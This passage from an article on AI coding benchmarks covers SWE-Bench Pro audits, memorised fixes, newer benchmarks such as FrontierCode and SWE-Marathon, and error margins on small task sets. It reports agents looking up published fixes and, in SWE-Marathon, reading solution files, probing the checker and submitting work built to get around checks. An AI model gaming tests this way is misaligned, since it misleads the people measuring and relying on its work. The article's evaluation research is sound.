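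Lucky guesses could account for the rest of the 80.3%. With the higher ceilings, the model must have passed at least 26 of 170 unfair tasks by the agents' count, or 36 of 180 by the engineers' count. That is a success rate of 15% to 20%, which is plausible if the tests require fairly obvious names. A score of 89.9% would require a rate of 56% to 59%, which is harder to explain by luck.

Models also do better when they already know about the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In the Django task, it wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` may have been added around version 4.1, a detail from the release notes. Knowing a popular project well helps a programmer work on it, but it doesn't help with a company's private code. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete gold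 patch from memory.

Some agents looked up the published fix while working on a task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the company behind the Cursor code editor, reports that blocking access to these fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8's lower score almost exactly matches the ceiling from the agent review, though this may be a coincidence. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models copied fixes. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Opus 4.8 in the index.

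Finally, the auditors may have judged some solvable tasks to be broken. OpenAI's two reviews disagreed on 49 tasks in total, and the number of individual disagreements could be larger. The ceilings are best treated as rough estimates, but they show that a model's failures, and many of its successes, depended on something other than its ability to program.

### The makers' repaired version

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and the AI company Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, or 66% in total. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 30%, which counts something different. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files used for grading, and another 15 repairs changed wording that wasn't faulty.

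If we count only the faults that OpenAI also looked for, Dan and colleagues list 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 15 with instructions that contradict the tests, and 34 with tests that check too little. The total is 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review. The agreement is encouraging, but the two groups may have flagged different tasks. Many of the repairs for unstated requirements were also small clarifications.

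To repair a task whose instructions lacked a requirement, engineers added the requirement rather than weakening the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. The automatic reviews also needed checking, since engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the final round.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code agent, solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). Claude Fable 5.1 solved two fewer. Every task was solved by at least one system, so the highest achievable score is now close to 100%, and the leading models have reached it.

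This suggests that broken tasks caused most of the remaining failures on the old version. One task was to list the apps installed on a Mac. The test checked for an app's name without the ending ".app", but the instructions didn't mention removing it. No system solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five in the later comparison did once the instructions included this detail. However, longer instructions also make a task easier, and some of the 89 removed tasks may have been difficult rather than unfair. The models may also have memorized some of the fixes. Dan and colleagues blocked access to the published code during the test, but the fixes are older than the models and could have been in their training data.

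## What do the newest benchmarks do differently, and at what cost?

By the time Scale AI had repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the leading models could solve almost all of it. Newer benchmarks are designed to stay difficult for longer. Some use fresh tasks or harder versions of old ones, some use private code from companies, some grade solutions by project maintainers' standards, and some include projects that would take a person weeks. The best models of autumn 2026 still score under 50% on several of them. However, most of the newer benchmarks have few tasks, are expensive to build or run, or produce results that outsiders can't check.

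### Fresh problems

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates. Testers can evaluate a model whose training data ends in March using only problems from April onwards, which it can't have memorised. Memorisation is a real risk. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the HumanEval and MBPP tasks most similar to their training data and those on the least similar tasks.

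But fresh problems haven't kept scores down. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 69% of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems that Sharifloo and colleagues gave it. By mid-2026, according to *BenchEvolver* (2026), frontier models solved over 99% of the newest easy problems and over 90% on average across all difficulty levels.

A problem's recent publication date only rules out that a model remembers that particular problem. Contests reuse a limited stock of techniques, and a model can learn those from old problems. *BenchEvolver* trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on LiveCodeBench problems from before 2025. The model's score on 80 hard problems from a later release rose from 40.0% to 45.1%. This is real learning, but it also means that a steady supply of similar problems can't keep a benchmark difficult. LiveCodeBench's problems are also self-contained, so it doesn't measure how well a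 model works with a project's own code.

DeepSWE applies the same idea to whole projects. It has 113 tasks in five programming languages, typically one per project, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Its builders commissioned the tasks instead of taking them from past pull requests. Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never added to the projects, so there is no published fix for a model to remember or look up. A hand-written program accepts any implementation that behaves correctly. DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index.

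Even so, the top scores are already close together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that six of seven models score between 67.4% and 74.1%, with GPT-6 Astra first. With only 113 tasks, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and made two of the seven models.

### Harder versions of solved problems

Writing new problems by hand is slow. BenchEvolver has a language model make harder versions of problems that models already solve, starting with the solution instead of the problem statement. As a made-up example, suppose a problem gives a list of daily prices and asks for the highest price between two dates, which takes a short loop. The model might change the solution so that it answers 200,000 such questions while the prices keep changing. The loop is now too slow, and the program needs a tree that stores the highest price for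 stretches of the list. The model then writes a matching problem statement and tests, and running the new solution produces the expected outputs.

The system checks each new problem by comparing the new solution, a slow but simple program, and answers to the public examples, the last two worked out from the problem statement alone. If the solution depends on a detail that the statement leaves out, the three are likely to disagree. BigCodeBench would have benefited from such a check, since many of its tests require details that the prompts don't mention. The system drops problems that can't be repaired. Several target models then attempt the rest, and the system keeps only the problems that they solve less often than the original.

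Using this procedure, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one accepted problem for 45 of 65 originals, and 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid. When the same model wrote the problem statement first, it succeeded with only 29 originals, and 79.3% of the accepted problems were valid. Claude Opus 4.7, not people, judged validity. Six experienced contest programmers separately reviewed 207 of the new problems and identified 30 types of algorithm and data structure in them, compared with 19 in the originals, so the difficulty doesn't come only from longer statements or odd edge cases.

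LiveCodeBench-Plus combines 64 of these problems, all of which also passed human review, with 27 difficult originals. The table shows the share of problems that five of the eight tested models solved.

| Model | Original hard problems | Their harder versions | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
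| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

The low scores are partly due to how the problems were selected. The system accepted a new hard problem only if GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on it, and LiveCodeBench-Plus includes only problems that the eight models together solved between 5% and 75% of the time. A model that played no part in the selection might score higher, and the eight included no Claude models. DeepSeek's sharp drop in score is also hard to interpret, because it reasoned at length and some of its failures may be due to the ten-minute limit on each request.

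The method that renews a benchmark can also produce training problems that help models do better on it. After training on problems it had made harder itself, gpt-oss-20b solved 38.2% of a separate set written by Gemini 3 Flash, up from 30.5%. Training only on the original problems gave 33.7%. These are the best results during training, so they somewhat overstate how well all the versions perform.

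AutoCodeBench, from Tencent, works in a similar order but produces far more tasks. A language model writes solutions and test inputs, a sandbox runs them to get the expected outputs, and the model writes the problem statements last. The benchmark has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages, many more than human authors could write at a reasonable cost. Without human authors, however, a model's misunderstanding can end up in the statement, the solution and the tests, and comparing them won't reveal it.

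### Code from private companies

Companies have large amounts of code that has never been on the internet and is full of custom dependencies that a model can't know. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made from such code, which Specific Labs licensed from the companies that wrote it. Its ten tasks involve things like billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system, often across several services. Eight combinations of model and agent each tried every task eight times, for 640 attempts in total. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%).

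Private code protects well against memorised fixes, although each test sends some of that code to the model's developer unless the model runs on the tester's own computers. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones, but they studied only four private benchmarks.

The main drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the public ones. If a third of Real-SWE's tasks had similar faults, a reader would see only a low score and might conclude that models are bad at billing software. Ramp SWE-Bench, which uses private code from the financial technology company Ramp, has the same weakness.

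Some benchmarks keep only part of their tasks private. SWE-Bench Pro has public tasks, tasks from startups, and 858 tasks from public projects that Deng and colleagues kept private. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 50 public and 50 private tasks. If both sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public tasks may have seen them in training. But with 50 tasks in each set, scores near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, so this comparison would detect only the most serious contamination.

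### Grading by maintainers' standards

METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass a project's tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build maintainers' judgement into the scoring. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks for their own projects and specified what a change must do before they would merge it into the project. They spent over 40 hours on each task, so the first version's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

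Some of the maintainers' criteria are blockers, which a solution has to meet to get any credit. The others cover qualities such as readable code and raise or lower the score of a solution that has passed all the blockers. Several kinds of check decide whether a solution meets the criteria:

- **Tests of the code** check whether it behaves correctly. For open-ended tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the solution, for example if it has given a function a different name.
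- **Tests written by the model** have to fail on the old code. If they pass there, they don't detect the problem that the model was supposed to fix.
- **Limits on the change** prevent the model from editing unrelated files or rewriting more than necessary.
- **A language model's review** covers matters of style and design that a test can't check.

Adapting the tests addresses the fault in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task, where a correct solution failed unless it used the name `get_annotation`. But the language model that adapts the tests or reviews the code can make mistakes, and a different grading model might give different scores.

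One task shows how strict the criteria are. The model has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled longer warnings in the second of these two ways (the messages here are made up):

```cpp
// accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";

// rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
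std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no ordinary test would detect the difference today. The second breaks the maintainer's rule because its last line bypasses the new function. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, half of the message would still go to the screen.

An experienced contributor could work out what this test requires, even though the task never mentions warnings with several lines, because it asks for the function to be used for all warnings. By contrast, nobody could have guessed the name `get_annotation` from the pylint issue. The fairness of FrontierCode depends on whether contributors could work out its other unstated requirements from the tasks. Outsiders can't judge this because Cognition, which runs the benchmark, keeps the tasks private.

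Other benchmarks leave little room for unfair tests by stating every requirement in the prompt. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model has to write a faster version of part of the graph library NetworkX. The prompt lists the kinds of graph that the hidden tests use and says the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. A prompt this detailed can't show whether a model understands what a user wants from a short request.

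Scores on FrontierCode have risen quickly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the slightly revised version 1.1. In October, Cognition released version 2.0, with tasks from 55% more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers. The table shows six of the eight models it compared.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
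|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 separates the models much better, with 27.8 points between the first and last of these six, compared with 10.4 on version 1.1. A solution that passes all the blockers can still lose points for style, so the score isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share of passing solutions must be at least as high as the score.

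Cognition has an interest in the results, because SWE-2 is its own model. SWE-2 ranks third on version 1.1 and sixth of eight on version 2.0, but probably not because Cognition tuned it to the older tasks. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 scores 5.8 points higher than that model on version 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0, so the training helped about as much on the new tasks as on the old ones.

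Independent confirmation is harder to find. The scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* come from Cognition's data. Lu and colleagues also state one of their main claims in two different ways. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications, which also include correct solutions that fail, than other leading benchmarks.

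Results on Senior SWE-Bench offer some support for the general approach. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 39.3% when the code must also follow the project's conventions. GPT-6 Astra's scores are 60.0% and 36.8%. These gaps of about 23 points are close to the 24 points that METR found with human reviewers, though the two studies used different tasks and standards.

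### Projects that take weeks

A task that takes a model many hours can be difficult even if every step is easy. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 such tasks, including rewriting the server management system Kubernetes in another programming language, building a C compiler, and making a working copy of the chat program Slack. Desai and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while the models had between two and ten hours.

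Checking such a large program takes more than a few unit tests. The Kubernetes task has about 3,600 tests, and a tool for Java programmers must match an existing tool's output in 68,186 cases. For the Slack copy and three other products, an AI agent also tests the finished program through its user interface. A task counts as solved only if all the required checks pass, so a program that is 95% complete gets no credit.

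Thirteen combinations of model and agent made five attempts at each task, 1,300 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in June 2026, with 26%. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. Most of these came from the agent resending its growing history to the model at every step. Among attempts at the same tasks, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most.

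Long tasks also give agents time to look for shortcuts. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent did something that looked like cheating, such as reading a solution file or probing the checking program, and in 10.2% it submitted work designed to get around the checks. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26.0% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Desai and colleagues report that the checks caught all 132 cases they identified, but note that both the checks and their review would have missed cheating that left no trace.

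Some failures have little to do with programming ability. In 141 of the 746 failed attempts that Desai and colleagues examined, the test system crashed before the agent did anything. Of the 526 failures they could attribute to the agent, 31% were timeouts, and nobody had told the agents how much time they had. A person who knew that only two hours were left might have finished a simpler version.

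A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round of testing costs tens of thousands. This limits who can repeat the results and how often developers can test a new model. *Marathoner* (2026) later reported that a model with only nine billion parameters beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon after training for long tasks, and that it wasn't optimised for any particular benchmark. Persistence may matter more than general ability here, but 20 tasks are very few for ranking two models that both fail most of them.

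### What small benchmarks lose in precision

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a score of 50%, this gives

50 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50) = 0.139, or about 14 percentage points

500 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 500) = 0.044, or about 4 percentage points

A model that scores 50% on 50 tasks might solve between 36% and 64% of similar tasks. This margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. At 40 hours per task, a version of FrontierCode with 500 tasks would need 20,000 hours of maintainers' time.

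FrontierCS 2, a benchmark released by Berkeley in December 2026, shows what this means for rankings. Each of its 48 tasks is a published computer science project with the central piece of code deleted, and the agent has to write a better version. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. This lead of 12.5 percentage points is smaller than the 14-point margin of error on Opus's score alone. Comparing the two task by task would be more precise, but even then the lead would be significant at the 5% level only if Opus had passed all 22 tasks that Astra passed.

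Repeated attempts at the same task reduce the uncertainty in a score less than they seem to. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars from the number of attempts, 100 for each combination of model and agent. For a score of 26%, this gives a margin of 8.6 points. But five attempts at the Kubernetes task are less informative than one attempt at each of five different tasks. If success depended only on the task, the 100 attempts would be only as informative as 20 attempts at different tasks, and the margin would be 19 points. For Fable 5.1's 38.8% on Real-SWE, the same two calculations give 11 and 30 points. The true margins lie between these figures, unless the aim is only to measure how well a model does on these exact tasks.

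The table compares one benchmark for each approach. The margins are for a score of 50% with one attempt per task.

| | Resistance to contamination | Fairness of tests | Tasks (margin) | Cost per run | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | good until new models train on the problems | good, contest problems are precise | 175 (±7) | low, one short program | yes |
| LiveCodeBench-Plus | similar, as the problems are public | checked by programs and people | 91 (±10) | low, one short program | yes |
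| Real-SWE | high, the code is private | outsiders can't tell | 10 (±31) | medium, an agent at work in a large codebase | no |
| FrontierCode | high, the tasks are private but the projects are public | maintainers' criteria, partly graded by a language model | 150 in the first version (±8) | medium, an agent's work plus grading | only through Cognition |
| SWE-Marathon | limited, many tasks copy public software | many kinds of check, but an undisclosed time limit | 20 (±22) | up to hundreds of dollars | yes, at high cost |

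Benchmarks with purpose-built or recently released libraries, such as Asper-Bench (250 tasks) and NdonnxEval (169 tasks), are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their libraries don't stay new for long.

### Should every leaderboard have an audit trail?

Ganhotra, whose article will appear in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for that part. Developers' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without describing the tasks.

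The proposal would provide information missing from current leaderboards. OpenAI published the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task. If 200 tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% may have solved all the sound tasks, or it may have solved all the broken ones and only 73% of the sound ones. A list of the broken tasks would show where the model falls in this range.

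One objection to an audit trail is that it could spoil the benchmark, because developers could use its list of the details that hidden tests require to train models to pass them. Adding the missing requirements to the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro, avoids this problem. But it wouldn't suit FrontierCode, which is supposed to measure whether a model can infer unstated requirements.

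Audits are also expensive, and their results don't always agree. Few university groups could afford to have five engineers review each suspicious task, as OpenAI did. Even then, OpenAI's engineers and its agents counted different numbers of broken tasks. A developer could choose whichever audit gave its model the higher score. Publishing both sets of verdicts would at least let readers see how much the score depends on that choice.

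Private benchmarks are the hardest to check, because a company that licenses its billing code for testing won't want the tasks published. An outside auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the tasks, and publish only the number of faulty tasks and the scores with those tasks excluded. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have less reason than the benchmark's owner to overlook a bad test.
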